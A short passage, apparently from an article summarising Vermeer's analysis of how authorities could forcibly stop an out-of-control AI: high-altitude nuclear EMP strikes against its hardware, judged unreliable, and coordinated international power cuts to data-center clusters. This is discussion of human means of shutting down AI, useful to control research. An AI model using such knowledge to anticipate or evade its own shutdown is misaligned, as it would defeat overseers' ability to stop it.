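Destroying the machines would be the equivalent of stopping the backends. Vermeer considers exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Data center walls might still protect the computers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

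Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. Where authorities can identify specific targets, cutting the power to a data center cluster or a region would probably work better and do less damage. To do that in several countries at once, they would need to agree beforehand on who switches off what.
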